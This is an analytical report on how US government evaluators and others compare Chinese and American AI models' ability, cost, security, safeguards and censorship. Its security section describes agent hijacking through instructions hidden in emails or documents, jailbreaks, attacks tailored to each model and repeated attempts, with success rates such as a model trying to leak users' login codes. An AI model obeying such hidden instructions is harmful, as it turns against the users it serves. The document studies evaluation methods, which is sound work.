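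The problem probably affects CAISI less than it would an evaluator with a more complicated model, because CAISI estimates only one number per task, its difficulty. The lag also depends on the models' estimated abilities. Each ability estimate draws on hundreds of tasks, so errors in individual difficulties should partly cancel out.

### What the margins of error cover

Readers can't interpret a margin of 28 points without knowing which sources of error it includes. CAISI and another part of NIST have published guidance on this question as NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that evaluators state their statistical model explicitly.

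The guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the test questions might by chance be easier or harder than the rest. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, shows GPQA-Diamond results in which some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

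CAISI's margins for individual benchmarks seem to be the wider kind, which allow for a different sample of similar problems. For SWE-Bench Verified, the standard-error formula that reproduces CAISI's figures is essentially what NIST calls the simple average method, which NIST considers valid for generalized accuracy.

They don't allow for a different choice of benchmarks. Replacing PortBench with another programming test, or dropping ARC-AGI-2, could move V4 Pro's overall score by more than 28 points, and CAISI doesn't say whether its overall margin accounts for this. In May it said it planned to publish a fuller account of the method. Until it does, readers should treat the eight months as a rough figure, even though the ability score behind it has a narrow margin.

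### Release dates

Counting from release dates is practical because they are public, but developers have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the measured lag between the countries' laboratories is too short; if the reverse is true, it is too long. scaling01 suspects that American companies spend more time on safety testing, which could make the true gap about a month longer than the measured one.

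The release date is the right date for a company that wants to buy a model or a defender worried about attackers, because neither the company nor the attackers can use an unreleased model.

### Why some gaps look so small

Other measures give a very different impression of the US-China race. Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 report that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

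Judgments of individual models differ just as much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had won praise for matching the agentic abilities of models like Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks older. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 overall to a model six months older.

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes produce Elo-style ratings. The top American model, Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

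That percentage has no useful meaning, because these ratings have no natural zero either. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time. That lead is small, probably in part because both models answer most everyday questions well. CAISI's 460-point gap, by contrast, reflects whether a model can solve a task at all, often a long and difficult one.

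Stanford HAI and CAISI also choose different Chinese models. Stanford lists GLM-5, with 1,454 points, as the top open-weight model on Arena, so the higher-rated Dola-Seed must be closed. CAISI's recent evaluations cover only open-weight Chinese models. Stanford also cites research suggesting that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

Arena's gap of 39 points is only 2.7%, but it corresponds to several months of progress. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in 13 months. At that pace, gaining 39 points takes about five months.

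Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks using IRT, so it is closer to CAISI's method. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of 8 months for V4 Pro is within that range. DeepSeek's own estimate of about 2 months is below it, largely because of the tests DeepSeek chose to report.

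The choice of index can change the estimated lag as much as the choice of tests does. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a trend-line lag of about three months with an index from the company Artificial Analysis and about six months with Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models have recently improved quickly.

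Epoch AI has also compared open-weight with closed models, regardless of country. In an earlier analysis, it estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months and 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points. The gap in general ability thus seems to have grown slightly, while UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had shrunk. Both findings can be right because the two organizations measured different abilities.

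The number of months a score gap represents depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If a Chinese developer had stayed the same number of points behind throughout, its lag in months would have fallen by almost half.

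## How the rival model for cost comparisons is chosen

CAISI chose a separate comparator for cost when it evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A low price matters only if the model can do the task. If V4 Pro is good enough for a task, it has to beat the price of the cheapest American model that is also good enough, and that model is rarely the most capable one.

### How CAISI arrived at GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI began with the American models and removed those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was left, and its overall ability score turned out to be close to V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored well above V4 Pro overall, so they must have been removed because of their price. CAISI doesn't define "significantly", but it accepted GPT-5.4 mini, which costs 29% more per output token than V4 Pro.

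CAISI then compared the cost of running the two models on the tasks that both solved, because a model that stopped early without solving a task would otherwise look cheap. CAISI left out two of the nine benchmarks. PortBench gives partial credit, which CAISI's cost method can't yet handle, and GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2 had technical problems. These were the only two private benchmarks, so the cost result is based only on public ones.

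On the remaining seven, V4 Pro was cheaper five times. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI gives no average, but these figures limit the possible range. If all five savings were 53% and one of the two losses were close to zero, V4 Pro would be about 32% cheaper on average. If four of the savings were close to zero and both losses were 41%, it would be about 4% more expensive. The two models could therefore cost the same on average, even though V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven.

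Five of the seven benchmarks are sets of exam questions, three of them in high school mathematics. The other two, SWE-Bench Verified and CTF-Archive-Diamond, involve long agent tasks, which are likely to cost customers the most.

Counting only the tasks that both models solve also leaves out money spent on failures. Suppose one model costs $1.00 per attempt and solves half its tasks, while another costs $1.20 and solves all of them. On the tasks both solve, the first looks 17% cheaper, but it costs $2.00 per solved task once its failures are counted. CAISI reduces this problem by picking a comparator of similar ability, but can't remove it, because two models with the same success rate can have very different costs on the tasks they fail. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each solved about 32% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles, so at least two-thirds of that benchmark had no effect on the cost result.

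### How the type of work changes the bill

Developers usually charge separately for three kinds of token: new input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the service has already processed and can reread cheaply. It matters most for agents. CAISI used these prices per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
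| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as the other model for new input, about a fifth as much for cached input and 23% less for output, so which one is cheaper depends on the job. V4 Pro would be cheaper for an agent that works through many steps and keeps rereading its own history, because most of its input would be cached. It would be more expensive for reading a pile of documents once and writing a short summary, because most of the input would be new.

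| Job | New input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long agent task | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | $0.38 | $0.45 |
| Reading documents | 500,000 | 0 | 20,000 | $0.94 | $0.47 |

V4 Pro is 16% cheaper for the agent task and twice as expensive for the documents. As a rough rule, if both models use the same number of tokens, V4 Pro is cheaper when it writes more tokens than it reads for the first time, and rereading tokens lowers its relative cost further.

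The models don't use the same number of tokens. An exam question is short and the reasoning behind the answer can be long, so output tokens account for nearly all the cost. If both models produced the same number of output tokens, V4 Pro would cost about 23% less than GPT-5.4 mini on such a question. To cost 41% more, it would have to produce about 80% more output tokens. Comparing list prices therefore can't replace measuring the total cost, as CAISI does.

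### Why the result reversed after September 2025

In September 2025, CAISI had reached the opposite verdict. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than V3.1 on average across all 13 performance benchmarks, according to NIST. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI explained its choice in the full report. It paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their class of performance, and acknowledged limits to the comparison. V3.1 therefore cost roughly 54% more than its rival. Even if V4 Pro cost 4% more than its rival on average in May, the worst result CAISI's figures allow, DeepSeek's relative cost had fallen by about a third.

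DeepSeek didn't achieve this by lowering its list prices. *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard for AI agents, lists V3.1's prices, and LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale vs GPT-5 mini Comparison* (2026) lists GPT-5 mini's. The table compares them with the May prices, per million tokens.

| | DeepSeek model | American comparator | DeepSeek's price as a multiple |
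|---|---|---|---|
| New input, September 2025 | $0.60 | $0.25 | 2.4 |
| New input, May 2026 | $1.74 | $0.75 | 2.3 |
| Output, September 2025 | $1.70 | $2.00 | 0.85 |
| Output, May 2026 | $3.48 | $4.50 | 0.77 |

Both companies charged two to three times as much for the newer model, so the relative prices hardly changed. The change in these two prices could explain a fall of at most about 9%, and only on work that was almost all output.

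The new comparator still mattered a great deal. V4 Pro would have cost about seven times as much as GPT-5 mini for new input and 74% more for output, and it would probably have lost the cost comparison on most benchmarks. But keeping GPT-5 mini might have broken CAISI's rule about ability. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1, the model GPT-5 mini had matched, solved 55% of SWE-Bench Verified. V4 Pro solved 74%. DeepSeek's model had improved enough to compete with a more expensive class of American model.

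The price of cached input explains some of the rest. According to Quartz (2026), DeepSeek cut its price for cached input by 90% in late April, just before CAISI published. At the old price of $0.145, the long agent task above would have cost $0.64 with V4 Pro, compared with $0.45 with GPT-5.4 mini. The cut could have changed which model was cheaper on an agent benchmark, but it would have made almost no difference on the five sets of exam questions.

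The remaining possible causes are the number of tokens the models used and CAISI's method. Ticong attributes part of V3.1's high cost to the extra passes it had to make because its context window, the amount of text it could handle at once, was only 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek advertises a 1-million-token window for the V4 models, so V4 Pro may have avoided some of those passes. The effect of the method is harder to assess because NIST announced an average over 13 benchmarks, while CAISI later gave a count and a range over seven. Without token counts for each benchmark, nobody outside CAISI can tell how much each cause contributed.

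### Which day's prices to use

CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, used DeepSeek's full prices. Quartz reports that a 75% discount was available until 5 May, so customers were paying a quarter of the prices in CAISI's table. At the discounted prices, V4 Pro would have cost 65% to 88% less than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks.

Ignoring a short promotion is reasonable, since a buyer planning months ahead can't count on it. But Zhang reports in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that DeepSeek announced on 22 May, three weeks after CAISI's report, that it would make this promotion permanent.

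Prices rose again on 16 August, when DeepSeek (2026) began charging different rates for peak and off-peak hours. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Pro's cached input at $0.022 off-peak and $0.044 at peak, about 6 and 12 times the price after the May cut. In September, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek would send all requests for V4 Pro to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, and bill them at that model's rates. Customers of DeepSeek's own service could no longer buy the model CAISI had priced. Other companies can still offer it because its weights are public, but they set their own prices.

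CAISI could publish how many tokens of each kind the models used on each benchmark, so that anyone could recalculate the costs when prices change.

### Why a stronger comparator makes the saving look larger

In July 2026, UK AISI compared the cost of each open-weight model with that of the closed models that had matched it on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. It did not filter the models by price, and it counted only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

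| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed comparator | Cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | 98% |

Part of V4 Pro's saving comes from the May price cut. UK AISI based its $1.19 estimate for a run of 100 million tokens on "current pricing". At the prices CAISI used, the same run would have cost at least $1.45 even if every token had been cached input, so UK AISI must have used the lower prices. If it priced the short tasks the same way, V4 Pro would have cost about $1.12 per task at CAISI's prices, still 91% less than Opus 4.5.

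Most of the saving therefore comes from the choice of Opus 4.5. It was one of the most capable models when Anthropic released it in November 2025, and it still cost about as much to run as Opus 4.6. Customers pay that much for a model that can do difficult work, but the extra ability is wasted on tasks that a cheaper model also solves every time. Counting only the tasks both models solve excludes the ones that might justify the higher price, so a top model almost inevitably looks like poor value.

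Opus 4.5 also wasn't necessarily the cheapest American model that could do these tasks. In CAISI's hacking puzzles, GPT-5.4 mini, which is priced far below an Opus model, did as well as V4 Pro. UK AISI doesn't claim to have looked for the cheapest alternative. It compared costs for the pairs of models that came out of its ability tests. Those costs are estimates, because UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and applied the developers' advertised prices.

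News reports often make the gap larger still by comparing the cheapest Chinese model with an expensive American one. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Flash charged about 28 cents for output that cost $25 with Opus 4.8, a 99% discount. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives the output price of GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, as $1.20 per million tokens, which makes the discount 77%. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% the day before V4 Flash came out, and at the old price the discount would have been 95%.

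### Whether the price filter is fair

One objection to CAISI's filter is that it partly decides the answer in advance. CAISI removes every American model that costs much more per token than V4 Pro, so the one that remains is certain to be fairly cheap. The result doesn't show how much a company that now pays for Opus 4.6 would save by switching to V4 Pro, although that may be the most common reason for considering a Chinese model. The filter also hides how few cheap American models were good enough, which is a finding about the market.

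The argument for the filter is that such a company could also switch to a cheaper American model. If GPT-5.4 mini does the work about as well as V4 Pro, most of the saving comes from giving up the flagship. CAISI's comparison measures only the rest, which comes from choosing DeepSeek. It is also a demanding test for DeepSeek, so V4 Pro's five wins out of seven are more impressive than a huge saving over Opus would have been.

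That defense holds only if CAISI found the cheapest suitable American model. Simon Willison's April price table lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, less than either V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, so it would easily have met the price condition. CAISI doesn't say whether it tested the model and found it too weak or never considered it. If Gemini was good enough, V4 Pro faced tougher competition than CAISI's result suggests.

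The filter was more misleading in September 2025 because NIST's summary didn't mention it. NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models lagged behind "U.S. models" in cost, and Axios repeated that they trailed far behind American competitors on both performance and cost. The cost claim was based on a comparison with a single small model, and the announcement gave no cost figures for GPT-5 or Opus 4. In May, by contrast, CAISI named the comparator and stated the rule for choosing it.

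## How security, safeguards and censorship are compared

CAISI also tests whether outsiders can make a model act against its user, whether a model helps people who want to cause harm, and how often it repeats the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A high score is usually bad in these tests, because it counts successful attacks, harmful answers or repeated CCP positions. The evaluator has to choose the attacks and which protections to leave on, in addition to the rivals and tasks it would choose for an ability test.

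### What the tests count

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a website. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents are vulnerable because they usually receive their instructions and outside data as one combined input.

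Jailbreaking means wording a request, such as one for help with a cyberattack, so that a model answers when it would otherwise refuse. The attacker is the user, unlike in agent hijacking, where the user is the victim.

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI describes five tests of this kind:

| Test | What CAISI counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with public attacks | Share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's task | 4 attacker tasks; 3 hiding places (email, calendar, documents); best of 31 attacks |
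| Hijacking with attacks developed for each model | Success rate of the best attack found so far | 1 attacker task; 1 hiding place; 5 runs |
| Malicious hacking requests | Share answered in full, and how detailed the answers are | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 jailbreaks |
| Sensitive biology questions | Share answered in full, and how detailed the answers are | Not stated |
| Writing attacks as an agent | Messages completed before the model refuses or a filter blocks it | 10 ExploitBench tasks, up to 300 messages each |

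CAISI uses other AI models to judge whether each answer fully complies with the request. It also counts the relevant keywords in each answer, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. It doesn't check whether biology answers are correct, so the biology scores measure willingness to help more than actual danger. A model that refused everything would get a perfect result, and the assessment doesn't test how often models refuse harmless questions.

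### DeepSeek's results in September 2025

In its first evaluation, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models, according to NIST. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

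The 12-fold ratio is less informative than the percentages behind it. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, or about nine times as often. If the American figure had been 3%, the ratio would have been 12, though R1 would have been no more dangerous. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so no ratio can be calculated.

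NIST used V3.1, the "best" DeepSeek model, for its headline result on performance and R1-0528, the "most secure", for hijacking and jailbreaking. This favors DeepSeek, because each result comes from the version that did best on that measure. But no single model achieved both results, so someone who chose V3.1 for its performance took on more risk than R1-0528's figures suggest.

NIST also changed the American models it used for comparison, testing R1-0528 against "frontier" models for hijacking and "reference" models for jailbreaking. It didn't specify in its announcement which of the four American models count as frontier. ComplianceHub's *The AI Governance Battleground*, a secondary source, gives GPT-5 and Opus 4 as examples. If those were the only two, the hijacking ratio leaves out GPT-5 mini and the open-weight gpt-oss.

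### Attacks that fit the model

An evaluator can make a vulnerable model look secure by using only old attacks. CAISI demonstrated this in January 2025 with an agent running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested the agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich built. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI staff then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest worked 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside for the final test.

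Attackers can also keep trying. On five attacker tasks, the success rate averaged 57% when CAISI tried each attack once and 80% when it tried 25 times. If each try had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so attacks on some tasks must have kept failing. CAISI suggests looking at each task separately as well as at the average. The average gives a harmless email as much weight as the theft of a user's files.

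CAISI later helped analyze a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so that result alone doesn't mean much. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't always more secure.

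Attacks that worked on the more secure models were particularly likely to work on the less secure ones, but not the other way around. An evaluator that develops attacks on a less secure model and reuses them on a more secure one may therefore underestimate how vulnerable the second model is.

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI picked the public attack that worked best on each model in practice scenarios, then measured its success in new scenarios. This is fairer than using one attack on every model, because some developers may have trained their models to resist that attack.

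### GLM-5.2's mixed results

CAISI failed to hijack GLM-5.2 with public attacks. When CAISI used software to develop attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. These attacks are more realistic because real attackers also adapt, but CAISI tested them on only one attacker task. It concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

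GLM-5.2 also refused most of the malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of the 30 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 did far better than R1-0528 had in September 2025, although CAISI may have used different requests. A set of 30 requests is large enough to distinguish a model that answers 94% of them from one that answers 8%, but not a model that answers 20% from one that answers 10%.

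GLM-5.2 was much less cautious when nobody stated a malicious purpose. It didn't refuse any of the 10 ExploitBench tasks, which required it to write working attacks. This is a small sample, so a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of them. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

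### Filters on one side only

CAISI left the American developers' filters on for the security and safeguard tests, although it had switched them off to measure ability. It ran the open-weight models without adding any filters.

The argument for this is that it matches what people get. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 for a cyberattack has no reason to add a filter and could also remove the model's trained refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

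The setup is less suitable for a company that wants to build an agent and worries about hijacking, because the company has good reason to add protection. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford advises companies to add a separate model that screens prompts and answers. For such a company, CAISI's test compares a finished American product with one component of a Chinese product. The company could also buy access through Z.ai's own service, which CAISI didn't test and which may have filters.

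The right settings depend on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | American models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| What can a malicious user get from each model? | Filters on | No filters |
| How well did each developer train its model to resist misuse? | Filters off | No filters |
| How secure a product could a company build? | Filters on | Filters the company would add |

CAISI ran only the first combination for its security and safeguard results. It could run the second fairly easily, because it already had access to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their filters.

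In the ability tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both outscored GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with their filters off, so their trained refusals didn't stop them from writing attacks. If the public versions are better than GLM-5.2 at declining this work, the filters are probably the main reason. The filters may also explain much of the difference in biology, but CAISI's results can't separate their effect from that of training.

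In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but they ran the American models with their filters off. The assessment therefore doesn't show how K3's safeguards compare with those of the publicly available American models.

### What gpt-oss can show

An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss is a useful comparator for DeepSeek's models because users can run both without filters. If gpt-oss resists attacks much better, open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's poor results.

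Hartford, who makes models without refusals, thinks the problem is common to open models and that CAISI would have found this if it had tested others, such as Mistral or Meta's Llama. He also calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no test results.

NIST's figures, however, suggest that a developer can release a model's weights and still train it to resist a common jailbreak. If the 8% is an average across all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, even if the other three answered none. R1-0528 answered 94%. A different jailbreak might have worked better on gpt-oss, and one model can't show how American open-weight models behave in general.

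Such training gives little protection against someone willing to modify the model. OpenAI tested this before the question came up in CAISI's comparisons. It trained a version of gpt-oss not to refuse and published the results, according to a review of OpenAI's safety tests by the evaluation organization METR (2025). Gpt-oss is therefore a better comparator for hijacking, where the person running the model wants its protections to work, than for deliberate misuse.

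### The censorship score

NIST announced in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American reference models. CAISI had asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. In its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defined its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question.

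The gap is wider in Chinese than in English. Ticong reports that V3.1 aligned with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, so its rate was about twice theirs in English and about five times theirs in Chinese.

The difference was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, which matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI found little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. The average of the Chinese and English scores is 16.5%, but the average across all four languages is only about 8% to 12%, if the Spanish and Arabic scores were no higher than the English one. For a company with English-speaking customers, the English score is more useful than either average, because both would overstate the censorship its customers are likely to see.

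Results could differ again in other languages. The think tank CEPA describes a Policy Genome audit of six models' answers to seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or included misleading details. Seven questions are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the Russian answers show that a model can also repeat another government's positions, which CAISI's score isn't designed to measure.

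The score may also miss censorship when a model declines to answer. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* gives the example of a Chinese ambassador who said in 2023 that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law. When the service asked DeepSeek about this in Chinese or English, it often replied that it couldn't answer. Such a reply doesn't agree with any talking point, so it could lower a model's CCP alignment score even though the model is withholding information.

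Hartford objects that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. This does limit what the comparison can prove, since a low score means that a model rarely repeats CCP positions, not that it is politically neutral. CAISI's narrower question still makes sense given its job of assessing foreign influence, and a buyer worried about Chinese censorship needs the answer whether or not American models have their own biases.

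The December comparison included only one American model, GPT-5, alongside Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528. CAISI left out DeepSeek's V3.1, although it used that model to judge how much Kimi K2 Thinking had improved on earlier Chinese models in ability. CAISI had also added questions and talking points since September, and it warns that the scores in the two reports aren't directly comparable. V3.1's 12% in Chinese and Kimi K2 Thinking's 26% therefore don't show that Moonshot's model is twice as censored. CAISI could have compared the two directly by running V3.1 on the new questions, as it did with the two older DeepSeek models.

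## Why results change between versions and over time

On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about 7 points behind the best American model in CAISI's May 2026 table, GPT-5.5, which scored 81%. V4 Pro and its score had not changed by the July table, but the gap had grown to 16 points because CAISI had added Mythos Preview, which scored 89.6%.

### Four causes of a changed gap

A gap is the comparator's score minus the tested model's score. It can change because the developer has released a better model, because the evaluator uses stronger rivals, because the benchmarks are different, or because the evaluator runs them differently. The way to measure one of these effects is to hold the other three fixed, and the published scores come close to allowing this in a few cases:

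| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model: V3.1 to V4 Pro | Opus 4 as rival; SWE-Bench Verified | 11.9 points behind | About 7 ahead |
| Rival: GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview | V4 Pro; SWE-Bench Verified | 7.4 behind | 16.0 behind |
| Benchmarks: CAISI's May set, with and without ARC-AGI-2 | V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro 14.4 behind on average | 12.1 behind |
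| Set-up: the Japanese institute's three scaffold settings | GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2; ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 13.7 behind | 31.1 ahead |

Changing the rival model on SWE-Bench Verified widened V4 Pro's gap by 8.6 points. American progress since the May evaluation accounts for 6.1 of those points, through Anthropic's release of Opus 4.8. The other 2.5 come from CAISI's decision to include the restricted Mythos Preview, which already existed in May.

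When an evaluator changes the benchmarks and the models at once, there is no single correct figure for how much each contributed to the change in results. An estimate based on one benchmark doesn't apply to another, because a model's gains can differ between them. From V3.1 to V4 Pro, for example, DeepSeek gained about 19 points on SWE-Bench Verified but only 11 on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science exam.

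### Four DeepSeek versions on one benchmark

CAISI has published SWE-Bench Verified scores for four DeepSeek models. The table compares each with Opus 4 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4 scored 66.7% in CAISI's December 2025 table.

| Version | Released | Score | Against Opus 4 | Against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 25.4 | −41.3 | −56 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 44.6 | −22.1 | −36 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 54.8 | −11.9 | −26 |
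| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 74 | +7 | −7 |

Because the rival is fixed, the table shows only DeepSeek's own progress, a large gain of 49 points in 15 months. But Opus 4 was almost a year old by April 2026, so beating it didn't put DeepSeek ahead of the American companies.

Comparing each DeepSeek model with the best American model in the same CAISI table shows how the gap between them changed. V3.1 trailed Opus 4 by 11.9 points, and V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by about 7. DeepSeek's score rose by 19 points while the best American score rose by 14, so about three-quarters of DeepSeek's improvement only matched the American gain.

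How much DeepSeek appears to have caught up also depends on which American company it is compared with. OpenAI's score rose by 18 points, from 63.0 for GPT-5 to 81 for GPT-5.5, and its lead over DeepSeek shrank only from 8 points to 7. Anthropic's score rose by 12 points from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and its lead shrank from 12 points to 5.

These comparisons combine scores from separate reports, which is valid only if CAISI used the same tasks, instructions, scaffold, token limit and scoring each time. The December and May tables have no models in common, so this can't be checked directly by comparing them. The May and July tables both include V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, and their scores match after rounding, but this may be only because CAISI reused the same runs.

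CAISI may have run or scored SWE-Bench Verified differently across its evaluations. In December and May, it described the score as the percentage of tasks solved. In July, it described the score as the percentage of relevant test cases that the model's code passed. A repair that passes nine of ten test cases would score zero under the first description and 90% under the second. The July wording is probably imprecise, because the uncertainties CAISI published for those results fit pass-or-fail scoring. CAISI also ran the benchmark with internet access at one stage, although the cheating it found was too rare to affect the results much. It may also have tested V4 Pro on only half of the tasks.

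None of these could account for a 49-point rise. They matter more for V4 Pro's 7-point lead over Opus 4 and its 7-point deficit to GPT-5.5, which are each only about twice the standard error of the difference. CAISI could remove most of the doubt by rerunning one old model, such as V3.1, with each new set of tests.

### How DeepSeek could gain ground and still look no closer

The December and May tables share four benchmarks. On these, the average gap between the best American score and that of DeepSeek's newest model in each table fell from 9.9 points for V3.1 to 4.8 for V4 Pro.

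The average gap across all the benchmarks in each table grew slightly, from 13.7 points to 14.4. The four tests CAISI dropped after December had an average gap of 17.6 points, because two hacking tests with very large gaps offset two knowledge exams with very small ones. The five tests it added had an average gap of 22.2 points.

| | V3.1, December 2025 | V4 Pro, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four shared benchmarks | 9.9 behind | 4.8 behind |
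| Benchmarks in only one of the tables | 17.6 behind | 22.2 behind |
| Whole table | 13.7 behind | 14.4 behind |

The shared tests exaggerate how far DeepSeek caught up, because three of them had become so easy that the leading models had little room to pull ahead. The whole-table averages hide DeepSeek's progress, because V4 Pro faced harder tests than V3.1 had. CAISI's combined ability score is designed to correct for differences in test difficulty.

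### Kimi K2 Thinking and its aging rivals

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and found it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's V3.1. These are the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | V3.1 | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 56.2 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
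| MMLU-Pro | 89.3 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | 83.2 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 83.8 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| Simple average | 72.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 81.3 |

The averages support CAISI's description. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 4.3 points higher than V3.1 on average, and its largest gain, on CVE-Bench, was equal to about two of the 15 tasks. It tied with Opus 4 on average but was much better at mathematics and much weaker at hacking and software engineering.

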